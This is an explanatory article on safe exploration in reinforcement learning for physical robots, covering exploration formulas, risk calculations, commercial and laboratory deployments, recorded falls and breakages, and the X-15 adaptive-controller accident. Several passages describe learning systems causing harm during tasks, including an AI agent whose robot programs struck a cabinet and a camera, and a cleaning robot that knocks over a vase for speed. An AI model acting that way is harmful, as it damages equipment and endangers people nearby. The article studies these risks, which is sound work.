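# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for machines that act in the physical world

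## What is exploration, and why is it risky on a physical machine?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best given what the system knows, to learn what they do. A bad trial in a video game loses points, but when the system controls a robot arm, a vehicle or a cooling plant, it can break equipment or injure someone. Research on safe exploration aims to keep such harm within a set limit during learning as well as after it.

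### One arm and one task

Suppose a robot arm bolted to a table has to put a green container in a bowl. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the arm's joint angles and the positions of the container and the bowl. An action is one command to the motors, such as moving the gripper a few millimetres. The reward is a number given after each action, here 1 if the container ends up in the bowl and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the system's observations to actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a stop or reset.

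*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this task for a Franka FR3 arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each episode lasted at most 30 seconds, or 512 action steps, about 17 per second. A human operator supplied the reward by marking each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy had never succeeded at the task before reinforcement learning began.

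That starting point shows why a learner has to explore. Formally, the aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards,

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods keep a running estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. But the estimate for an action that the arm has never tried is a guess, and if the guess is too low, a greedy policy never generates the data that would correct it. An arm that has found a grasp that works four times in ten will go on using it, though another grasp might work nine times in ten.

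Machines trained without exploration can perform worse. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) trained simulated walking machines with and without random variation in their actions. Without it, the average score fell on three of the four tasks, by about a third, a quarter and a seventh, and hardly changed on the other.

### The common rules for exploring

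The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the learner takes the action it estimates to be best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks uniformly at random from the set of actions $A$. Every action, however bad its record, therefore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$ of being chosen.

Boltzmann exploration ties the probability of an action to its estimate:

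$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\hat Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\hat Q(s,a')/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly Boltzmann exploration spreads its choices across actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) compares this rule with epsilon-greedy on a choice between two actions. If their estimated rewards are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ still takes the worse action 5 percent of the time, while Boltzmann exploration with $\tau=1$ takes it about once in 3,000 choices. If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, Boltzmann exploration takes the worse action 45 percent of the time, which is sensible because the estimates barely differ.

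Motor commands are continuous quantities, so on robots the usual practice is to add Gaussian noise to whatever the policy proposes:

$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu(s_t)$ is the policy's own command and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random disturbance. A related device puts the randomness into the objective itself. The learner maximises reward plus an entropy bonus,

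$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its choices widely and zero when it always does the same thing. Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm in robotics, works this way.

The last family rests on optimism about the unknown. The upper confidence bound rule takes the action with the highest value of

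$$\hat\mu_t(a)+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_t(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log(T^2/\delta)/N_t(a)}$, for $T$ rounds and a confidence parameter $\delta$, which makes the sum a ceiling that the true average reward very probably does not exceed. Another optimistic algorithm, R-max, treats whatever the learner has not yet explored as if it paid the maximum reward.

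These formulas contain estimates of reward, counts of trials, and constants that set the amount of randomness, but no term for damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about epsilon-greedy, which explores by picking actions at random, and R-max, which favours whatever is unexplored. Neither tries to avoid danger. Optimism can be worse than random choice. If an arm has never driven its gripper into the table at full force, optimism gives that action the largest possible bonus because there is no data on it.

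Giving damage a large negative reward helps, but the learner usually lowers its estimate of a damaging action's value only after the arm has done the damage. Even then, epsilon-greedy keeps choosing that action with probability $\varepsilon/|A|$. Constrained Markov decision processes track damage separately from reward and set a limit on it, but they don't specify how the learner finds out which actions cause damage.

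Theorems about good exploration don't help much here either. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* explains that the upper confidence bound rule achieves the best possible balance between exploring and exploiting, but this result measures performance by lost reward and applies to bandit problems. In these problems, as Murphy notes, the learner's choices yield information but do not otherwise affect the environment. A physical machine's choices can also do damage, such as snapping a gripper.

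### What a machine adds to a game

Unlike a game, a physical machine cannot be restarted in the same condition as before, and this matters even when no single action looks dangerous. Raffin and colleagues tried ordinary Gaussian noise on the tendon-driven neck of a humanoid robot, sending a new command 30 times a second. They had to stop early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons, which friction on the bearings would have broken. Each command kept the tendon forces within the set limits of 10 to 40 newtons, but alternating between commands so quickly still caused damage.

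Smoother noise is easier on a robot's motors, but it can carry the robot further from where it started. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) moved a simulated Fetch arm by noise alone for episodes of 50 steps. With "white" noise, which is independent from one step to the next, the gripper's greatest distance from its start averaged 24.5 cm. With "red" noise, in which each disturbance resembles the last, that average rose to 61.4 cm, while the jerkiness of the commands fell 19-fold. An arm that travels further comes into contact with more of its surroundings, and López and Cruz warn that correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. Amodei and colleagues had raised the same worry in general terms, arguing that a machine that consistently follows a bad plan may do more harm than one that twitches at random.

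Even robots designed for reinforcement learning wear down as they learn. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot for researchers to train outside a simulator, with oversized motors so that it would survive random movement. They still cut the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because those actions could damage the robot. As it learned, the robot wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction under it. By the end of training, the robot therefore differed slightly from the one that had produced the early data.

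A bad policy can also easily put a system into a state from which it cannot recover, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out, and on real tasks a person often has to reset the scene after every episode. Robots can learn without these resets, but *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found this harder, and much harder when the robot worked from camera images. Lupu and colleagues chose a back-and-forth walking task so that nobody would have to carry the robot back to its starting point, but they still had to pause runs to free its legs from the cables.

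Resets also bring people close to the machine. Someone puts the container back on the table, untangles the cable, or watches the attempt to score it. The exploration rules apply in the same way whether or not a hand is in the machine's path, unless a sensor detects the hand and some part of the system acts on the signal.

Delay makes mistakes harder to correct. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists unknown and possibly large delays in actuators, sensors and rewards among nine obstacles to practical use. A robot arm keeps moving while the program computes its next command, unlike a turn-based game, which waits. If the policy sends 20 commands a second and each takes a tenth of a second to have an effect, it has sent two more by the time a sensor registers the first. Careful engineering can make such delays manageable. *Setting up a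 Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) describes how attention to the timing and order of computations made learning on a UR5 industrial arm repeatable, over runs of several hours and on different physical robots.

Researchers still face these problems. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) names safety, the burden of resets and the number of trials needed as frequent constraints on training directly in the real world. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes attempts to replace unsafe trials on the robot with a learned simulator that generates what the robot would observe after each action.

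### How small risks multiply

A physical robot cannot practise faster than real time. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) observes that the only way to collect data faster is to add robots. The following example uses invented numbers to show how adding robots affects risk.

An arm acts 20 times a second, slightly faster than the Franka arm above, and so takes 72,000 actions an hour. One percent of them, 720, are random. Suppose that one random action in 10,000 does damage. The arm then suffers 0.072 incidents an hour, or one about every 14 hours. For a fleet of 100 arms,

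$$100\times 72{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.0001 = 7.2 \text{ incidents an hour.}$$

Only one action in a million does any harm, and something breaks roughly every eight minutes.

The result is a product, so it is only as accurate as the numbers multiplied. The least certain of these is the chance that a random action does damage. If it were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, a single arm running nonstop would have an incident about every 58 days, and the fleet would have one every 14 hours. The share of random actions is easier to check, and 1 percent is modest. One of the two algorithms on the Open Ant used $\varepsilon=0.255$ and chose one of eight movements every half second, so it made about 1,800 random choices an hour. Developers often lower the share as training goes on, so the incident rate need not stay constant.

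The calculation also assumes that each random action carries an independent risk of damage. This is doubtful, because a command that lasts a twentieth of a second barely moves an arm. Damage may require a run of commands in one direction, or thousands of reversals like those that frayed the tendons. The calculation also assumes that the non-random actions are harmless, but a half-trained policy can make mistakes without any added noise. Lupu and colleagues saw occasional runs in which performance dropped to almost nothing before recovering, and they could not establish why. Finally, the calculation ignores the severity of damage, so a scratched gripper counts the same as a broken wrist.

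A fleet of a hundred arms does damage a hundred times as fast as one arm, but it also gathers data a hundred times as fast. If the arms pool their data and the task takes a fixed number of trials, the total damage is the same as for one arm working a hundred times as long, but there is less time to notice a problem and stop.

Lupu and colleagues report one broken leg in 20 hours of learning, split into fifteen 80-minute trials. One break is not enough to establish a rate, and a missing screw may have contributed to it.

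### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

Harm during learning comes from exploratory actions and from policies that are still poor. A finished policy can also do harm, but for different reasons. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop, which is a failure of exploration. The robot might also knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. More practice would not fix this, since the reward does not account for the vase. A trained policy can also fail in conditions that its training did not include, such as on a factory floor when the robot practiced in an office.

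Developers can often remove the exploration noise once training ends. López and Cruz tested their policies without it and measured the roughness of the training movements separately. Across four simulated tasks, policies trained with red noise performed about as well as those trained with white noise, but their training movements had only about a third of the jerk. Testing only the finished policies would not have revealed this difference, so a good final success rate is poor evidence that the learning was safe.

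Learning safely doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. If a cautious learner never goes near the edge of the table, it collects no data about the edge, and the finished policy may behave badly when someone sets the container down there.

Training and use are clearly separated in time only when the policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes once it is put to use. Lupu and colleagues built their robot to study machines that keep adapting while they work. Such a machine continues to explore around the people and objects near it.

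## Which machines learn by trial and error on real hardware today?

Few publicly documented machines keep exploring while they do paid work. The best-documented commercial machines that run on reinforcement learning did their trial and error in a simulator. A newer group practises on real hardware for minutes or hours, usually in a laboratory or at a training site, making small changes to a policy that already works fairly well. Nobody seems to have published a count of these machines, so this picture rests on individual cases, and for several of them the manufacturer is the only source.

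Developers can train a policy in simulation and freeze it, adjust it on the real machine and then freeze it, retrain it in batches from data that a fleet sends back, or let it keep updating while the machines work. These options differ greatly in how many untested actions a real machine takes.

The usual way of grading progress in the field does not show that difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorts published work into six levels of real-world success. Level 0 covers policies that have worked only in simulation. Levels 1 and 2 cover limited and then diverse laboratory conditions, levels 3 and 4 cover confined and then representative real operation, and level 5 is a commercial product. The survey separately records whether each project trained the whole policy in a simulator, trained most of it there before some learning on the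 robot, or used no simulator.

A level describes where a policy has worked, regardless of where it learned. A robot can reach level 5 without exploring on real hardware, while a laboratory arm at level 1 may have done all its exploring on hardware. The laboratory arm is the more interesting case for safe exploration.

### Simulation, then a frozen policy

Walking is the clearest commercial success. Tang and colleagues list four-legged locomotion among the areas where reinforcement learning has produced mature solutions. They cite ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, which report using it in robots for work such as industrial inspection and delivery. Researchers typically trained the early walking policies in simulation, then ran them on the robot without further learning. Some teams first recorded data from the real robot to model its motors more accurately, which required moving the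 robot but not letting a half-trained policy control it.

Humanoid robots can learn to walk in the same way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a neural network to control its Figure 02 robot. The simulator ran thousands of virtual robots in parallel, each with different physical parameters, and exposed them to varied terrain, slips and shoves, gathering years of experience in a few hours. The reward favoured human-like motion, accurate speed, low power use and staying upright when pushed. Figure then put the network on real robots without further tuning and showed ten of them walking with it.

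By Figure's account, the robot did no exploration on real hardware. The real robot can still fall, because the simulator only approximates it. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained this way is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

Operators of expensive equipment have also chosen to train controllers in simulation rather than on the hardware. A tokamak is a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils, and losing control of the plasma can damage the vessel. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in a simulator and then ran it on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, where it commanded 19 coils but did not learn during the experiments.

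In chemicals, the automation company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR announced in 2022 that a reinforcement learning controller had autonomously run part of a distillation process for 35 consecutive days. It too had learned in a plant simulator, and it had finished exploring before the live run began.

### Short practice on the real machine

The starting point for learning on hardware has changed since Tang and colleagues published their survey in 2024. Developers can now begin with a pretrained vision-language-action model that already succeeds at a task half the time, and use reinforcement learning to fix the remaining failures. The Franka arm in the previous section is a harder case than most recent ones because it had never succeeded at its task before reinforcement learning.

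Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, confine practice to the steps where a pretrained policy usually fails. They freeze that policy and train a small second network to correct its commands. The robot executes

$$a_t=\mathcal C\big(\bar a_t+B\odot M\odot u_t\big),$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the frozen policy's command and $u_t$ is the learned correction, with every component between −1 and 1. The mask $M$ selects which movements the correction may alter, $B$ sets the largest alteration to each, and $\mathcal C$ applies the robot's own command limits. Exploration consists of adding Gaussian noise to $u_t$ and clipping the result to the same range. However unlucky the noise, the correction can't exceed $B$, and it can't touch a movement outside the mask.

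In one task, the robot sorted small LEGO bricks. The frozen policy had learned from demonstrations with larger bricks, so it often closed the gripper too little, and the learner had to explore little more than how far to close it. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks that the robot sorted before the deadline rose from 54 to 82 percent. On a cable task, 29 minutes of practice at inserting the plug helped to raise success on the whole task from 50 to 95 percent, measured over 20 attempts. These times exclude resets and pauses for training. The robots ran at about 30 control steps a second, so in 17 minutes the correction could be wrong on any of about 31,000 steps.

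The corrections stay fixed after training. Keeping the original policy frozen seems to matter too. Su and colleagues gave the same practice time to another method that also updates the pretrained model, and it performed worse than before the practice. It sometimes failed at a step it had previously done reliably, such as unplugging the cable.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let a robot practise for longer and with less supervision. Their system, FIND, controls a Franka arm at a table with cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. It has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer, so that the end of one attempt can serve as the start of another. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene, works out which tasks are possible and later judges whether the attempt succeeded. Each possible task gets a weight of

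$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. If the arm opens the drawer 18 times in 20 but hangs up the mug only 8 times in 20, it will practise the mug six times as often whenever both are possible. This is an efficient way to learn. It also steers the machine towards the attempts most likely to go wrong.

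FIND limits the damage from bad corrections in two ways. First, as in the LEGO work, a frozen model supplies the basic command and the learned correction has a maximum size. Second, ten networks estimate the reward with and without the correction, and the arm uses the correction only if their average estimate is higher with it by a set margin. Otherwise the arm carries out the frozen model's command. Removing this check weakened learning considerably. But the networks learn from success and failure at the task, so they don't estimate damage separately, and a correction that earns the reward while scraping the drawer would pass the check.

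In one six-hour run the arm made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because an object had landed in an awkward pose. That is an intervention rate of 6.6 percent, counting repairs to the scene but not takeovers of the controls. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Across five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

Both of these systems worked in laboratories. The best-known claim of doing the same in a factory comes from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the company's account of a pilot with Longcheer Technology, which manufactures phones and tablets for other brands. AgiBot said that its robots learned new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes, then ran stably with a 100 percent completion rate, and could retrain quickly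 when the product changed. The announcement describes the setting both as an active line and as "near-production conditions". It omits the number of trials, the size of the exploratory movements and the number of spoiled parts, so it is hard to say how much the robots explored or how risky it was.

### Do the Longcheer robots still learn?

The pilot led to a production deployment. The published evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the robots on the line are no longer learning there.

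AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that several of its G2 robots had joined human workers on Longcheer's tablet line in Nanchang. The robots pick up tablets, place them in test fixtures and then sort them. The company reports a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and a success rate above 99 percent. It mentions reinforcement learning once, as one of several features, including simulation-based validation and on-device intelligence, that help the system set up quickly and run stably. It doesn't claim that the robots update their policies on the line. Loading test fixtures is also a different job from the assembly work that the company associated with the 2025 system.

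Later figures show so few failures that they leave little room for experiment. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports that eight robots completed 64,828 tasks at the plant over six days in June, with a success rate of 99.99 percent by AgiBot's data, which allows for six or seven failures. On a chip-testing line in Shanghai, the same model of robot achieves 99.999 percent with a cycle of under 25 seconds, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026). At 25 seconds a cycle, a robot running nonstop would fail about once every 29 days. A robot trying out unfamiliar grasps would struggle to match these rates, but one making tiny bounded corrections, like those in the LEGO task, might still match them. The success rates alone therefore don't rule out learning.

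It is unclear whether the six-day run in June counts as mass production. AgiBot had described the line that way since April, but Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls the run "prototype validation". According to Gasgoo, the public material also does not show how many engineers work behind the scenes or how long the robots take to recover from a fault.

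Data from such deployments appears to feed later versions. IT之家's *智元第15000台通用具身机器人精灵G2量产下线* (2026) reports that AgiBot's Yao Maoqing said in June that placing robots in many industries lets them gather data from the physical world and makes the product smarter and more stable. The same report lists tools for reinforcement learning on real robots among the G2's features. 第一财经's *智元精灵G2在龙旗科技产线承担喇叭BOX安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026) reports that the Longcheer robots took on a new assembly job in November, fitting speaker boxes, but does not explain how they learned it.

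The most specific account, 紫牛新闻's *接手产线上最枯燥的活儿，精灵G2机器人在华天科技南京工厂上岗* (2026), describes robots at a chip-testing plant in Nanjing and credits their reliability partly to BEE, an algorithm that learns on real robots from human corrections. The robot copies people's corrections to a movement when they are consistent and explores for itself when they disagree. AgiBot's robots therefore probably learned some of their factory skills through exploration on hardware. The report does not specify whether this happened on the production line or before the robots arrived there.

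The Longcheer robots probably learn a job, run it with a frozen policy, and receive a new policy when the job or the software changes.

### Retraining from fleet data

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the batch approach as a cycle of collecting data, training and deploying. Their example is the robot policy π*0.6, which improves through repeated rounds of training on recorded attempts. Between rounds, the policy on each robot stays the same, and engineers can test a new version before sending it out. The drawback, Wang and colleagues point out, is that the robots adapt slowly when conditions change.

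*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes 96 AgiBot G2 robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. They worked at a single data collection site, not in a factory. In one working day, with an hour off for the operators' lunch, they made 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours. Success on the task rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data.

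An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy learns to imitate only the actions from successful attempts. The system also takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before a failure, searches the successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more often on what the robots did there. In a smaller test with 16 robots, switching off this search lowered the success rate from 86.7 to 64.2 percent.

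Imitation may not sound like trial and error, but the mathematics shows the connection. Let $J(\theta)$ be the probability of success for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $T_c$ be the number of action sequences in an attempt. If the successful attempts come from the current policy, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A\mid o)\;\big|\;\text{success}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta)}{T_c\,J(\theta)}.$$

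The left side is the average direction in which imitation pushes the parameters, given an action sequence $A$ and an observation $o$. The right side points in the direction that raises the chance of success fastest. A small enough step of imitation therefore has the same kind of effect as a step of reinforcement learning. In practice, some stored successes come from older versions of the policy, so the equation holds only approximately.

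The fleet also needs failures to learn from. If the failure rate during the day stayed between its initial and final values, the robots failed between 160 and 2,050 times. A failure here might be no worse than putting a charger in the wrong compartment.

The run produced 30 faults on 22 robots. Most began with computers or networks, but nine were hardware faults in parts such as joints, batteries and sensors, or one for every 73 robot-hours. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not attribute the faults to exploration, and robots doing this much work would have some faults even with a frozen policy. The count leaves out slow wear and damage to the objects on the table. It is still more useful than the numbers most projects publish, because it comes with the hours of operation needed to calculate a rate.

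With eight robots instead of 96, the policies for packaging phones and assembling a stool ended up worse after more practice. A fleet that deployed every update immediately could spread such a setback to all its machines.

The training computers kept updating this system's policy and sending new versions to the robots during the day, so it doesn't fit neatly under batch retraining. It also differs from learning in use, because operators watched over the robots' safety and reset the scene after attempts, and no customer was waiting for the boxes.

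### Learning continuously in use

Wang and colleagues aim to remove that separation. In their system, 16 two-armed robots share one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots act on their own, though people occasionally take over. A central learner trains the policy on a mix of their new experience and older recordings, and regularly sends the improved version back to the fleet. The average success rate reached 95 percent, and training typically took a few hours of real interaction.

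*Learning while Deploying* shows that a shared policy can improve while a fleet of robots runs it. The results come from a test fleet working on a chosen set of tasks, so they are weaker evidence about how the method would perform in a shop where customers move around and the tasks change from week to week.

Cooling systems provide the best historical examples of exploration in working facilities. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic and colleagues (2018) let a controller learn on a server floor at Google. For a few hours, it varied fan speeds and water valves at random within a range chosen to be safe. It then fitted a simple model of how temperature and airflow responded, and used the model to choose its settings. The range limit kept the exploration safe. It also helped that a server floor warms up over minutes, which leaves time to step in, whereas a gripper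 can hit a table in a fraction of a second.

After a related Google system took control, its energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months as it gathered data, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control*. Google kept it within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the approach at two commercial sites. Their controller started from recorded data, had to stay within limits on the live plant, and saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other.

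These accounts are four to eight years old, and current practice may differ. They still describe something closer to learning during normal operation than anything AgiBot has documented at Longcheer, because the controllers were gathering new experience from facilities that people were relying on.

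## What harm has learning on hardware done?

Most of the recorded harm has been to the robots, which have fallen, worn down their feet, overheated their motors and occasionally broken a part. Three fatal accidents, one in a rocket plane and two on the road, also come up in discussions of machines that learn or adapt, but none of them involved a reinforcement learning system that was exploring.

### Falls, breakages and stopped runs

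Walking robots provide the best counts, because a fall is easy to see and usually ends the attempt. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) had a HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot, learn to walk on an office floor and on outdoor cobblestones. They compared a policy that set a target angle for each joint with one that adjusted where the robot put its feet during a built-in trot. All but the first run used CrossQ, a variant of Soft Actor-Critic that learns from fewer trials.

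| Place and task | Method | Minutes | Falls | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward | Joint angles, Soft Actor-Critic | 40 | 43 | 0.013 m/s |
| Office, forward | Joint angles | 25 | 15 | 0.85 m/s |
| Office, forward | Built-in trot | 30 | 38 | 0.3 m/s |
| Outdoors, forward | Joint angles | 19 | 19 | 0.25 m/s |
| Outdoors, forward | Built-in trot | 17 | 39 | 0.33 m/s |
| Outdoors, any direction | Joint angles | 25 | 6 | None: it stood still |
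| Outdoors, any direction | Built-in trot | 33 | 43 | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways |

The seven runs took 189 minutes, including resets and final tests, and the robot fell 203 times, slightly more than once a minute. In the run with the fewest falls, the robot learned to stand still, so a low fall count means little unless the robot also learned its task.

With the built-in trot, the simulated robot never fell, but the real one fell 120 times, three times as often as with the joint-angle method and the same algorithm. Bohlinger and colleagues attribute many of these falls to their own protective limits, which activated when a joint came close to the end of its range. A person had to step in after every fall. Bohlinger and colleagues warn that falls can damage hardware, but they give no count of broken parts.

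Humanoids lose their balance more easily, and few teams have let them learn on hardware. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg, from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm lifted it whenever its body tipped too far or pulled too hard. With this support, it doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes of practice and learned from scratch to swing itself back and forth in 15 minutes. The team chose a light robot partly so that it could practise unattended without damaging itself or the room.

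Robots that don't walk tend to hit things instead. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes programs for robots and revises them after trials. One program turned a wheeled robot on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. Another made the robot lift a bucket while squatting, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the machine. On a Franka arm, an awkward posture drove the elbow into a camera. The agent added a rule only after each incident, such as checking the floor area that a turn would sweep. These three incidents don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show the kinds of mistakes a learner can make when it changes whole plans and not just small motor commands.

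Breakages are rarer than falls, partly because researchers design robots with breakage in mind. The Open Ant, which broke one leg in 20 hours of learning, has 3D-printed legs so that users can replace them quickly. Lupu and colleagues offer a version of the robot for about $500 instead of $2,200, but warn that its plastic-geared motors wear and overheat more easily.

Larger robots can be harder to protect. *ASAP* (2025) reports that two Unitree G1 humanoids were "broken to some extent" while performing agile movements to collect data. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), however, reports 38 falls on surfaces including concrete, with no damage except two failures from loose screws and glue. After most of the falls, the robot was running again within 3 to 5 seconds.

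The two humanoid studies both tried to transfer policies learned in simulation to real robots. We can learn little from their falls and breakages about the harm done by exploration on hardware, because exploration may not have caused them.

### A test for exploration harm

A trained policy can overheat a motor even when it is not exploring. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot walked on flat ground at 1 metre per second with a 3 kg load on its back. Under a policy trained without motor temperature in the reward, a front knee motor overheated after 7 minutes and the robot could not go on. A second policy, trained with temperature in the reward, kept the robot walking for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. More careful exploration would not have prevented the overheating, because nothing in the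 first policy's reward discouraged it.

Four questions, asked in order, separate the likely causes:

1. Did the machine correctly carry out the command it received? If a screw worked loose or a cable failed, the harm is an ordinary fault.
2. Would the finished policy, with exploration switched off, have given the same command in the same situation? If not, the harm came from learning.
3. Did the reward or the safety budget count this kind of harm? If not, the objective was wrong.
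4. Did training include situations like this one? If not, the policy met something unfamiliar.

The added noise frayed the tendons on the humanoid neck that Raffin and colleagues tested, so that damage counts as exploration harm. The problems with screws and glue in the Berkeley robot were ordinary faults. The knee overheated because of a wrong objective. The G1 robots probably broke for the same reason, because *ASAP* proposes policies that take damage into account as a remedy.

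Some cases have more than one answer. The Open Ant's leg may have broken because of a missing screw, the strain of learning, or both. Answering the second question also requires a log of the command, the noise added to it and the policy version.

### The X-15 accident

The best-documented death involving a machine that adjusted its own controls happened decades before modern robot learning, in the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet. The air there is so thin that a tail movement that would turn the plane sharply in dense air had almost no effect.

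The third X-15 carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that compensated for this by changing its own gain. The gain is the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. For pitch, in simplified form,

$$\delta = k\,(q_m-q),$$

where $q_m$ is the wanted rate of rotation, $q$ is the measured rate, $k$ is the gain and $\delta$ is the tail movement. If the gain is too low, the aircraft wobbles. If it is too high, the tail overcorrects and the corrections grow. Engineers call the value at which this starts the critical gain, and they wanted the MH-96 to stay close to it.

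The controller found the critical gain by raising $k$ until a small oscillation appeared. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the quantity that drove the adjustment as

$$y=|G_f\,\delta|-k_{\text{set}}.$$

The filter $G_f$ keeps only the frequencies at which instability would show up, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain went up when $y$ was negative and came down when it was positive.

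This works only while the oscillation is visible in the signal. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it failed. In thin air the gain rose to its maximum. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the critical gain fell, but slack in the control linkage hid small oscillations, so the controller reduced the gain too late. A large or sudden command could then saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation completely. With no oscillation to measure, the controller raised the gain even further.

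The tail then began to swing, and the swings grew until the tail reached its actuators' limit of 26 degrees per second, after which the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave the pilot with no control of the other. According to NASA, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights. Electrical noise could instead drive the gain too low.

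Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline of the 15 November 1967 flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after Major Michael Adams launched, the motor of a probe in an experiment on the wing began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, about four minutes into the flight, entered a spin. Adams came out of the spin upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into the oscillation, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) conclude in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the acceleration had incapacitated Adams, who died in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

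Analysts disagree about how much the controller was to blame. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight in 2008, treating the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun and fell into a similar oscillation. The match is suggestive, but they had no flight recordings and reconstructed the events largely from radio transcripts, and their model did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They also showed that a modern adaptive controller could handle the same fault, and concluded that it would have made every X-15 flight safe, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one simulated fault.

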